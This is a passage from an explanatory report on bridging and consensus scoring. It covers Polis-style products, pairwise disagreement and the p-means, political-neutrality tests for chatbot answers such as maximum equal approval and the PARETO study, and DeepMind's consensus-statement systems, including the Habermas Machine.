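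The match fails if "everyone" means every participant. Polis counts groups, so an individual's influence depends on which group they are in. One more approver raises the product by 10% in a group that has 10 approvers, but by only 1% in a group that has 100. *Groups and consensus*, written for users of a similar tool, says that groups have equal weight whatever their size, which means that people in small groups generally have more influence each.

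Multiplying individual votes wouldn't solve this. If a yes is worth 1 and a no is worth 0, a single no makes the product zero. Making each no worth a small positive value, such as 0.1, avoids that, but then the product depends only on how many people vote no, so it ranks outputs the same way as a count of approvals. Any rule that uses one yes-or-no vote per person and treats everyone alike can depend only on that count, so the bridging in these scores comes entirely from dividing people into groups.

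The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies together the parties' gains over a fallback, meaning what each party would get if the talks failed. Suppose a chatbot's current reply has approval rates of 0.20 and 0.45 in the two groups from the table. The substantive answer improves on it by 0.65 and 0.05, for a product of 0.0325. The bland answer improves on it by 0.35 and 0.10, for a product of 0.035, so the bland answer now wins. Polis in effect sets the fallback at zero approval from everyone, which is convenient but has no particular justification in bargaining theory.

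Approval rates are not utilities either. A rate of 0.5 could mean that half the group loves a comment and half hates it, or that nobody feels strongly. But the product gives the same ranking even if one group is so strict that it approves every comment at half the rate it otherwise would, because every score is halved. Under the minimum, that group's rates alone would determine most of the ranking.

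### Equal rates or equal numbers

When two groups are the same size, the product and the minimum are both highest when a fixed number of approvals is split evenly between them. When the sizes differ, the product favors equal numbers of approvals from each group, while the minimum favors equal approval rates. Blair and colleagues give the example of a population of 100, split into groups of 70 and 30, and a comment that 60 people approve.

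| Approvers in the larger and smaller group | Approval rates | Minimum | Product | Pairs of approvers from different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 756 |
| 30 and 30 | 3/7 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 900 |

For a fixed total number of approvals, the minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, while the product is highest when both groups have the same number of approvers. An extra approver raises the product by a larger proportion in a group with 18 approvers than in one with 42, so moving approvals from the group with more approvers to the group with fewer raises the product until the numbers are equal. If the smaller group has too few members to match the other, the product is highest when all of its members approve.

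Blair and colleagues use "proportionality" for the principle behind the minimum and "connectivity" for the principle behind the product. The term "connectivity" comes from counting a connection between any two approvers from different groups.

Connectivity is meant to protect groups from being overruled, but it can favor a comment that most of the larger group doesn't approve. With 30 approvers in each group, 40 of the larger group's 70 members don't approve the comment, yet it outranks one that 60% of each group approves. This is defensible if the purpose is to find a comment that links as many individuals as possible across a divide, but proportionality fits better if the purpose is to find one that each group could accept. The difference is negligible for groups of nearly equal size, such as Democrats and Republicans in a balanced survey.

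### Letting every comment divide the participants

Blair and colleagues' main objection to Polis and Remesh is that both use a single division of the participants, which can miss other important divides. Their alternative uses every comment as a division. To score comment x, they take another comment y, separate the people who approve y from those who disapprove it, and see how well x does with each side. They repeat this for every y and average the results:

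B(x) = (1/m) × Σ_y b(a₁, a₂; w).

Here m is the number of comments, a₁ is the approval rate of x among people who approve of y, a₂ is its approval rate among people who disapprove of y, and w is the share of people who approve of y. The function b combines a₁ and a₂ and could be a product, a minimum or something else.

In their smallest example, voters 1 to 4 out of six approve comment x, and voters 1 and 5 approve comment y. Comment x is approved by one of the two people who approve y (1/2) and three of the four who disapprove y (3/4), so it scores 3/8 with the product and 1/2 with the minimum. When the voters are grouped by their view of x instead, the approval rates for y are 1/4 and 1/2, so y scores 1/8 with the product and 1/4 with the minimum. By both scores, x bridges the divide over y better than y bridges the divide over x.

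They prove that a bridging score has this averaged form if and only if it meets three conditions. Anonymity means the score doesn't depend on which person cast which votes. Homogeneity means duplicating every voter doesn't change the score. Additivity means that if the same people vote on two sets of comments, a comment's score on the combined set is the average of its scores on the two, weighted by the number of comments in each.

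Anonymity and homogeneity are hard to object to, but the proof relies mostly on additivity, which is more debatable. Additivity requires each comment to contribute independently of the others, which rules out methods such as clustering that look for patterns across many votes at once. It also means that 20 near-copies of one comment count as 20 divisions. If people in a housing consultation posted 20 versions of a complaint about parking, comments that bridge the parking dispute would get high scores.

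Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a pool of comments that reflects the real divisions. They expect contentious issues to attract more comments, which would give those issues more weight, and they suggest that moderators or language models could reduce the weight of platitudes and off-topic remarks. They also note that a population with two hostile camps can get the same averaged score as one with many different opinions, because the calculation takes only two comments at a time.

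### Counting pairs of people who disagree

The averaged form still requires a choice of b. Polis's plain product works poorly here because it ignores group sizes, which now vary from one division to the next. Suppose 30 people on each side of a division approve a comment. If the sides have 70 and 30 members, the product is 0.43. If they have 50 each, it is 0.36. The scores differ only because the 40 people who don't approve are split differently between the sides.

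One could argue for either ranking. Objections that come from both sides may seem more serious, for the same reason that approval from both sides seems more valuable. On the other hand, a large united group of objectors may deserve a veto. Blair and colleagues choose not to take a position and require the score to ignore where the disapprovers are. The resulting function, which they call pairwise disagreement, is

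b = 4 × (a₁ × w) × (a₂ × (1 − w)).

Each term in brackets is the share of the whole population that belongs to one side and approves x. The factor of 4 lets the score range from 0 to 1. The score is 0.36 in both cases.

When this function is averaged over all comments, each pair of people who both approve x contributes the share of comments on which they disagree. The sum over all such pairs is the comment's score, up to a constant. A pair adds more the more often they disagree, and nothing if they agree about everything else. This is very close to the definition of bridging as endorsement by people who otherwise hold opposing views, and it needs no groups. An extra approval can only add pairs, so the score also satisfies monotonicity, which the Community Notes intercept can violate.

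Two of the paper's theorems show that, up to a constant, only this function meets certain conditions. Both assume that the score doesn't depend on how disapprovers are distributed and that doubling two equal approval rates quadruples the score. The first theorem adds only that the function must rank comments as Polis does whenever the group sizes are fixed. The second doesn't refer to Polis, but requires that approval from only one side gives a score of zero and that moving an approval to the side with fewer approvers raises the score in proportion to the gap between the sides.

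The assumption that doubling the approval rates quadruples the score is a matter of taste, as Blair and colleagues admit. If doubling the rates only doubles the score, the same reasoning leads to a variant they call harmonic pairwise disagreement. The original score equals the average disagreement among a comment's approvers times the square of its overall approval rate, again up to a constant. The variant doesn't square the approval rate, so it gives relatively more weight to the disagreement among approvers.

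*Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) applies a related idea to cities that let residents choose which projects to fund. One of its measures scores a set of funded projects by counting the pairs of voters who approve at least one of them in common. Another also counts pairs linked through a chain of projects. Neither measure accounts for how much the voters in a pair disagree. When only one project is funded, both measures count the pairs among its approvers, so the most popular project always gets the highest score.

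### What the theorems say about p

For those who prefer proportionality, Blair and colleagues offer the p-means. They prove that, for a given amount of approval, every p-mean with p below 1 is highest when the two sides approve at the same rate. At p = 1, the split between the sides makes no difference. The minimum is the only function that also ranks comments as Remesh does and returns the common rate whenever both sides approve equally.

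A more general theorem shows that only the p-means with p no greater than 1, again up to a constant, satisfy three conditions. First, the function must transform each side's approval rate in the same way, average the results weighted by group size, and convert that average into a score. Second, scaling both rates by the same factor must scale the score by that factor. Third, for a fixed amount of approval, no split can score higher than an equal one.

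The theorem allows every value from the plain average to the minimum, so someone who accepts all its conditions still has to decide how much approval from one side can make up for a loss on the other.

### Tests on French elections and Polis votes

Blair and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters in practice, using records from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which 2,597 and 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. They compared pairwise disagreement and the minimum, both averaged over the divisions made by every candidate, with their own version of Polis's method.

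In 2002, pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. The minimum and the Polis method ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with only 30% approval but more varied supporters. Both choices are reasonable. In 2007, the centrist François Bayrou, with 47% approval, came first under both new scores but 11th of 12 under the Polis method, which ranked Arlette Laguiller first even though her supporters were fewer and more alike than Bayrou's.

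The 2007 result shows how badly one unlucky grouping can distort the product, but it is weaker evidence for the new scores. Blair and colleagues judged candidates by their approval and by how much their approvers disagreed. Pairwise disagreement multiplies these same two quantities, so it could never choose a candidate who was worse than another on both. An election with 12 candidates also gives a clustering method much less information than a typical Polis conversation, which has over a hundred comments.

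Missing votes are a more practical problem. The median Polis dataset in a public library of voting data contains only 15.5% of the possible votes. Blair and colleagues hid parts of the French data at random and checked how closely each method's ranking matched the one it produced from the complete data. The rankings from the two new scores stayed close to their complete-data versions, while the Polis method's ranking deteriorated noticeably once more than half the votes were missing.

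But Polis doesn't choose comments at random. Gelauff calculates that, under its intended formula, a comment that its first ten voters all agreed with has 121 times the priority of an otherwise identical one that they all disagreed with. When Blair and colleagues simulated this selection, the Polis method did even worse. With few votes, its ranking tended to run opposite to its ranking on complete data.

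These tests measure stability, and a score can be stable without being right. They also rely on an imitation of Polis that groups everyone once at the end, while the real software updates its groups as votes arrive. The researchers checked the imitation on a Polis dataset with 371 comments. It reproduced the official scores exactly when given Polis's own groups. When it formed the groups itself, the overall ranking was similar, but at least one comment's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limits what can be concluded about the real Polis from the simulations, and also supports the complaint that the product is very sensitive to how the groups are drawn.

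The paper's theoretical guarantee for incomplete votes is of little practical use. The number of voters it requires grows only slowly with the number of comments, but it is already too large for a typical conversation. With 54 comments and about 16% of the possible votes, the guarantee requires more than a billion voters to estimate pairwise disagreement to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Blair and colleagues say that their bounds may be infeasible at Polis's current scale and rely on the experiments instead.

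Their last test used a real conversation of that size, in which 339 people discussed Seattle's $15 minimum wage, and each method ranked a different comment first. The top comment under pairwise disagreement had 72% approval and called the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality. The top comment under the minimum had 63% approval and said no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. The top comment under the Polis method had 59% approval and warned that customers would face higher prices and might go out less. A city council that read only the top comment would therefore see support for the policy under two of the methods and a concern about its cost under the third. Blair and colleagues think the minimum's top comment looks the most bridging, because the people who approved it held a wide range of opinions, but nobody asked the participants which comment they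 saw as common ground.

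## Balanced approval as a test of political neutrality in AI answers

Approval rates can also define political neutrality for a chatbot. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes that an AI should answer questions about controversial issues so that as many people as possible on each side say the answer fairly includes their view, with about the same share of each side saying so. He calls this maximum equal approval.

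Balanced approval is based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors revise an article on a dispute until the main parties agree that it presents their own views accurately, even if they still disagree with each other. To turn this policy into a measurement, Stray would survey people on each side about several possible answers and choose the one with the highest level of approval that both sides reach. He guessed that even the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side, but an AI should still give that answer.

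### What the raters judge

People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it. Someone who wants stricter gun laws can approve of an answer that makes the case for gun rights, as long as it also makes her own case well. Both sides can therefore approve of the same answer and still disagree just as strongly about the law.

This test depends on what the survey asks. Stray wants to ask people whether a text fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want. In his 2025 research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI*, he planned to count the share of each side that said yes.

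For the main results of the study that followed, Stray and colleagues used a broader question. They asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", which someone could endorse because the answer took their side. Participants also rated six other statements, including that the answer was fair, that it included their view and that they could trust the AI. The seven ratings tended to rise and fall together and showed the same general pattern, so the broader wording probably didn't change the main findings.

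Whether people agree with an answer does affect how they rate it, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, their approval was about 0.06 higher for an answer that argued for their own side than for one that presented both sides. Their fairness ratings differed by 2% or less. This is partly reassuring, because people don't seem to think that including the opposing view makes an answer unfair. But they also consider an answer that argues only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, so a developer who asked only one side couldn't use its fairness ratings to tell the two apart.

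### The argument from trust

Stray rejects two simpler definitions of neutrality. The first, never shifting anyone's political opinions, would require a chatbot to withhold good evidence, because such evidence shifts opinions. The second, stating only facts, would still let a chatbot mislead through its selection of facts, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

Stray and colleagues start instead from the purpose of neutrality. In conflict mediation, a neutral party keeps the trust of both sides. If liberals and conservatives each relied on a chatbot that only their own side trusted, they would lose a shared source of information and find every other dispute harder to settle. Both sides have to approve of an answer because a side that considers it unfair will stop using the chatbot.

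The requirement that both sides approve equally comes from political theory. Jürgen Habermas held that citizens should take part in public debate on an equal footing. John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on would want both sides to get a fair hearing. Stray adds that the people on each side deserve equal respect even if one side's ideas are much worse. An answer may still persuade readers, provided both sides accept that it argues fairly.

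One objection is that treating unequal sides equally preserves the power of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would. They add that people often disagree about which side has the power, and that favoring either side would defeat the purpose of keeping everyone's trust. The argument about minorities doesn't always hold, because a small group can be rich and well connected. The researchers accept that one side's approval should sometimes count for more.

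Their survey gives the trust argument some support. People who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again. But they said so moments after reading a short text, so their responses are weak evidence of what they would rely on for months.

A shared source also has to give its users similar answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The shift is small and the results are preliminary, but a test that shows everyone the same text would miss it.

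### How the PARETO study worked

Stray and colleagues collected ten questions on each of the 20 issues for their dataset, PARETO, almost all from Reddit. The questions ranged from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. One asked whether abortion should be legal, while another asked why affirmative action isn't racist.

The researchers generated eight answers of about 150 words to each of the 200 questions. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an answer for each side and a balanced answer that combined the two. The balanced answer had a short opening, two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, and a closing paragraph on the tradeoffs that didn't take a side. The researchers varied which side came first.

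Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each issue, and rated the seven statements for each answer. This produced 208,152 ratings, or 29,736 per statement. An answer's score with a side is the average rating from people who hold that side's position on the issue, whatever their party. A rating of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". Because the scores are averages, a score of 0.70 could mean that nearly everyone approved mildly, or that 70% approved strongly and 30% disapproved strongly.

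The researchers then looked for the approval frontier on each issue. An answer is on the frontier if every other tested answer that scores higher with one side scores lower with the other. They picked the frontier answer whose two scores were closest together.

| Answer | Score with conservative side | Score with liberal side | Issues on the frontier (of 20) | Issues where it was the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
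| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

### What both sides would accept

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. Approval from both sides was harder to win on abortion and health care. Average approval from a side rarely passed 0.70, which is a little short of "agree", so there is room for better answers than those in the study.

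Each issue's scores combine the answers to ten questions, so they can identify the best kind of answer but not the best individual text. If the two sides were equal in size, about 93 people from each side rated each kind of answer on each issue. With a typical spread of ratings, chance could move a score by about 0.06, so the best kind of answer on any one issue is uncertain. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

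People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that argued for their own side. The drop was less than 10% on average, and about the same for liberals and conservatives. The size of this drop indicates how tempted users might be to leave a balanced chatbot for a partisan one.

The temptation would be greater on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and cutting police funding, where liberals' fell by 14%. The researchers attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Approval may also have fallen because the balanced answer had to shorten each side's case, possibly dropping the arguments people cared about most.

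### Which way the default answers leaned

Four of the five default answers scored higher with liberals than with conservatives. The gap was 0.12 for GPT, about 0.1 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. Any general wariness of AI among conservatives can't explain much of the gap, because they rated the balanced answer almost as highly as liberals did. The lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech most of the default answers scored higher with conservatives.

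Grok had almost no average gap between liberal and conservative approval, partly because its leans on different issues canceled out. Liberals scored its answers higher on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives scored them higher on deportation and transgender athletes. Its answers scored only about 0.6 with each side and reached the frontier on just one issue. Grok would be the most neutral default if the average gap were the only test, which is a good reason to require high approval as well as balance.

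Researchers who measure slant directly have found a similar lean. As Stanford Graduate School of Business reports, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. A developer can learn from a slant rating which way an answer leans, but not whether either side would accept it.

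Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a newer study that compared about 148,000 texts from six models with the positions of the Swedish parties. All the models except Grok were usually near the middle. GPT mostly produced neutral, balanced texts, yet it had the largest gap in PARETO. The two studies covered different countries and tasks. The Swedish team also classified the wording of texts without asking readers what they thought, and a neutrally worded text can still please one side more than the other.

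Stray and colleagues found that answers to charged questions, especially the default answers, got lower approval than answers to neutral questions. A test that uses only neutral survey questions will therefore tend to overstate how well a chatbot does with users who already have strong opinions.

### What people disliked

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and the researchers used GPT models to sort the comments. People strongly disliked 8% of the answers they read, meaning their average rating over the seven statements was 0.25 or less. They strongly disliked 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of default answers and 4% of balanced answers. The most common complaints were that an answer was one-sided or oversimplified the issue. People also objected to generic talking points and to answers that ignored the user's concerns, and some found it dehumanizing to apply cost-benefit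 analysis to a moral question.

Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% complained that it was one-sided, although it gave each side the same space. This fits the "hostile media effect", a well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A fifth found the balanced answer unclear, twice the rate for default answers. People who liked the balanced answers praised their tone and impartiality, but only 3% mentioned evidence, compared with 10% of those who liked a default answer.

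### The levelling-down objection

Suppose one answer has approval of 0.85 from one side and 0.50 from the other, and a second answer has 0.50 from both. Anyone who insists on equal approval must choose the second answer, which is worse for one side and no better for the other.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. *Levelling down revisited*, by Lang, explains that Derek Parfit raised it against the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. That view seems to imply that making the better-off worse off improves matters in one respect, even if nobody gains. Larry Temkin replies in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection is not as devastating as many have thought. For chatbot answers, the best defense of levelling down would be that a visible gap in approval makes the less satisfied side distrust the AI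 over time, an effect PARETO didn't test.

Stray's first definition was open to the objection, because it required the same percentage of each side to approve. The 2026 paper avoids it by putting the frontier first. An answer with approval of 0.50 from both sides isn't on the frontier if another has 0.85 and 0.50, so the researchers discard it before they compare gaps. In symbols, if s₁ and s₂ are an answer's scores with the two sides, they choose

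y* = the answer on the frontier that minimizes f(s₁, s₂),

where f measures imbalance. They consider three versions of f: the difference |s₁ − s₂|, the log ratio |log(s₁/s₂)|, and −min(s₁, s₂), which is the maximin score with its sign reversed.

In theory, all three versions lead to the same answer. Small changes in wording should shift approval slightly, so Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be nearly continuous. If some answers on it favor one side and some favor the other, it must cross the line of equal approval exactly once. The answer at that point also has the highest minimum approval. If another answer had a higher minimum, both sides would approve of it more, so the first answer wouldn't be on the frontier. Maximum equal approval is therefore a maximin rule when every possible answer is available.

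In practice a developer has only a few answers to choose from, so something close to levelling down can return. For example, one answer might score 0.80 with the first side and 0.60 with the second, while another scores 0.55 and 0.61. Both are on the frontier, because each does better with one side. Ranking by the difference or the log ratio puts the second answer first, even though it lowers the first side's score by 0.25, raises the other's by only 0.01, and reduces the lower of the two scores from 0.60 to 0.55. Ranking by maximin or the Nash product puts the first answer first. This is a strong reason to use the maximin version whenever the choice is limited.

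The Nash score can differ from maximum equal approval even on a continuous frontier. Suppose the first side's approval rises by 0.02 for every 0.01 that the second side's falls, so that s₁ = 1.8 − 2s₂. Equal approval and maximin both choose 0.60 for each side. The Nash score, s₁s₂, is highest at s₁ = 0.90 and s₂ = 0.45, because until that point the first side's approval rises by a larger percentage than the second side's falls. In the p-mean family, maximum equal approval corresponds to the minimum, which is the limit as p → −∞.

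PARETO can't show which rule is best, because the same kind of answer usually wins regardless of the rule. The balanced answer won on 12 issues under all three versions of f. Based on the table's averages, it also has the highest product, at 0.47, followed by Claude's default at 0.45.

Stray and colleagues cite Rawls's veil of ignorance in support of equal approval, but Rawls used it to defend the difference principle, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst-off as much as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason to choose this principle is that everyone does better under it than under an inefficient strict equality. Rawls's reasoning therefore supports maximin, and equal approval only where the two rules coincide.

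### Whether neutrality is possible or desirable

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI can be truly neutral. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. Refusing to answer implicitly favors the stronger side. Even a commitment to hear everyone rests on values such as tolerance. Training data and human raters also introduce biases that developers don't know how to remove completely.

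They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Many people prefer an AI that shares their opinions, and an answer that covers every viewpoint can overwhelm a reader. If one side's sources are less reliable, treating both sides alike may give readers worse information.

Fisher and colleagues still think that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do it. In a single answer, an AI can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a public account of its biases. The eighth approach relies on a market in which people can choose among AI systems with different leanings.

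Maximum equal approval is a way of presenting all reasonable views, with a survey to check the result. Much of the impossibility argument doesn't apply to it. Stray agrees that AI can't be free of values, and he defines neutrality by how people on each side receive an answer, so nobody has to find a position without a viewpoint. Approval scores also let neutrality be a matter of degree, as Fisher and colleagues think it should be. Ruth Appel, the impossibility paper's second author, also contributes to Stray's project.

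They differ more over whether a market of AI systems with different biases would help. Fisher and colleagues see it as one possible route to neutrality, although they warn that it could confuse people and spread misinformation. Stray thinks it would direct citizens into comfortable bubbles, and he points out that no company can work out the right stance on every issue in every country. A product with many users therefore needs a sensible default, even if partisan alternatives exist.

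The harder problem is deciding which views to include. Fisher and colleagues note that people disagree about which views are "reasonable". Stray and colleagues would include a position if enough people hold it, whatever its merits. They admit that choosing the cutoff is difficult, and they make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence.

### The risk of false equivalence

Including views because they are popular can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. Fisher and colleagues warn that this "both-sidesism" may mislead people about which views are credible. In their tests of older models, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time when asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the researchers thought these questions called for a direct answer.

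Maximum equal approval applies only to real controversies, so it wouldn't require a range of viewpoints on a right that almost everyone accepts. Stray wouldn't want a chatbot to hedge constantly about the shape of the earth. But if a user believes the earth is flat, Stray would want the chatbot to include the best arguments for that belief, hoping that the arguments against it would be more convincing. He thinks leaving out the supporting arguments would be disrespectful to the user.

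Stray and colleagues also expect raters to punish misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward claims that both sides consider honest. PARETO doesn't test this expectation, which concerns factual accuracy. The 2025 proposal included factual questions with widely accepted answers, but the study covered only policy questions that depend on values.

Few participants complained of false balance. It came up in about 10% of the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, or roughly 15 of the about 3,700 times someone read one. But readers misled by false balance would have no reason to complain about it.

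A balanced answer may also fail to weigh the arguments it lists. Under the scoring guide in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), answers get a lower helpfulness score if they list facts about both sides without any evaluation or synthesis. PARETO's balanced answers ended with the tradeoffs and avoided taking a side, so some of them might score poorly on helpfulness.

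Experts could catch errors that both sides overlook. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts and turned their editorial standards into a flowchart for judging whether an answer is approximately neutral. The standards vary by type of question and include a check for answers that treat well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals. This addresses false equivalence more directly than an approval survey does. But a side that distrusts the experts has little reason to trust an answer because the experts approved it, and the case for maximum equal approval depends on keeping that side's trust.

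## Language models trained to write statements a divided group will endorse

Balanced approval tests whether both sides would accept an existing answer. A related line of work trains a model to write consensus statements, which are texts intended to win the endorsement of a particular group of people who disagree. The members first write down their opinions, and the model drafts statements from these opinions. A draft scores well if those same members are likely to agree with it.

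This approach treats each member as a separate party and combines the predicted agreement of four or five individuals, so it doesn't need the opposing groups that Polis and Remesh rely on. This works because the ratings are graded, which lets the rule consider how strongly each person agrees or objects. On a seven-point scale, it can prefer five mild agreements to three strong agreements and two strong objections.

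### From five opinions to one statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind on a 70-billion-parameter language model called Chinchilla. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 small groups, and asked them political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each question went through five steps:

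1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. Chinchilla reads the question and the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that member would agree. It does this for every member and every draft.
4. A welfare function combines the members' predicted scores, and the draft with the highest result goes to the group.
5. The members rate the statement for agreement and for quality.

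The researchers also used the ratings as training data. They fine-tuned Chinchilla on drafts that people had rated highly for quality, regardless of position, so that it would keep producing varied drafts. They trained the reward model on pairs of drafts that the same person had rated differently, so it learned which of two drafts someone with a given opinion would prefer. The system uses predicted agreement to choose among finished drafts, whereas reinforcement learning would use it to directly train the model that writes them.

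The welfare function is

W = [(1/n) × Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where u_i is the predicted agreement of member i, n is the number of members, and α is the degree of aversion to inequality. This is the p-mean with p = 1 − α, applied to individuals with equal weight. The main results used the average (α = 0), which is the utilitarian score over persons.

### How well the statements did

In a test with 224 people, groups gave the trained system a higher average agreement rating than an untrained Chinchilla 82% of the time when the untrained model had only instructions, and 80% when it also had examples. On questions that divided a group, every member at least mildly agreed with the trained system's statement 41% of the time. For the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, the figure was 32%, no better than for the untrained versions. The selection step therefore seems to account for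 the gain in unanimity, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

People also preferred the system's statements to their fellow members' opinions. The average statement beat the average opinion 78% of the time, and the best statement beat the best opinion 65% of the time. This is a low bar because members wrote their opinions to explain their own views, not to win over the group.

In a better test of the idea, the researchers secretly withheld the opinions of one or two of the five members from the model for some drafts. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The model was evidently tailoring its statements to the opinions it was given. The gap is modest, perhaps because the excluded members often shared views with someone whose opinion was included.

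A statement tailored to a group isn't always a compromise. One group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and three of them opposed a ban. Bakker and colleagues published the members' ratings of several drafts, on a scale where 4 is "neutral" and 7 is "strongly agree".

| Draft | Members' ratings | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not at home (trained system) | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3 |
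| Ban it at home if children are present (no selection step) | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Ban it at home (untrained, with examples) | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2 |

The winning draft adopted the majority's position with a small concession, and the one member who wanted a ban still disagreed. In another published example, the "consensus" on housing subsidies was a sentence supporting them followed by one member's opinion, copied almost word for word, even though another member had opposed subsidies entirely.

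### Testing three welfare functions

In the smoking example, the average, the geometric mean and the minimum all pick the same draft. Bakker and colleagues tested whether this was typical by selecting statements under each of the three functions and asking groups to rate them. If the functions worked as intended, the statements chosen for their average should have had the highest average rating, and those chosen for their minimum should have had the highest minimum rating.

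Neither happened, and the only reliable difference was the opposite of what was expected. Statements chosen for their average rating got a higher minimum rating than statements chosen for their minimum rating. The researchers suggest that a draft that raises average agreement usually raises the lowest rating too, so the functions tend to favor similar drafts.

The functions also had little room to differ in this experiment, because all the drafts came from one model and about half of the questions in the main evaluation didn't divide the group at all. As with Remesh's predicted votes, one wrong prediction can change which draft has the highest minimum.

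The training method creates another problem for the minimum. The reward model learned only from comparisons between drafts rated by the same person, which show how much more that person likes one draft than another but not how much they like either. Suppose one of two members rates drafts X and Y at 7 and 5, and the other rates them at 3 and 4. The minimum favors Y. If the reward model overestimates both of the second member's ratings by 5 points, it still predicts that member's preference equally well, but the minimum now favors X. The average favors X in both cases. Using the minimum requires scores that are comparable between people, and this training did not ensure that they were.

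The choice of welfare function made no detectable difference to how people rated the statements. The researchers compared ratings, not wording, so it is less clear how often the functions selected different texts. Having a selection step mattered more, raising the rate of unanimous agreement from 32% to 41%. The result applies to groups of four or five choosing among 16 similar drafts, and it may not hold for two large, hostile groups or for a model trained directly on the score.

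### The Habermas Machine's simulated election

DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, replaced the welfare function with a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after Jürgen Habermas, who theorized that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Chinchilla again drafts 16 statements and a reward model again predicts each member's reaction, but the system keeps only each member's predicted ranking of the drafts.

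Several of the same researchers explained the change two years later in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They write that a welfare function assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's. It may also reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a draft. Rankings do not require that assumption, and they give people less reason to exaggerate.

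The Habermas Machine combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time. If a majority prefers one draft to each of the others, that draft wins. Sometimes no draft does this, because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The method then measures each chain of victories between drafts by its narrowest victory and picks the draft with the strongest chains. Nearly identical drafts don't split the vote, which is important when one model writes all of them.

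This rule can pass over a compromise that every welfare function discussed so far would choose. Suppose the five members of a group would rate two drafts as follows:

| Draft | Members' ratings | Average | Lowest | Members who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's position | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Compromise | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 2 |

The compromise has the higher average, product and minimum, but the majority's draft wins the vote 3 to 2, so the Schulze method is not a bridging score. The Habermas Machine can still produce bridging statements, because the model writes its drafts from everyone's opinions and the vote may be between several compromises. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer who wanted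 more protection for minorities could change only the voting rule.

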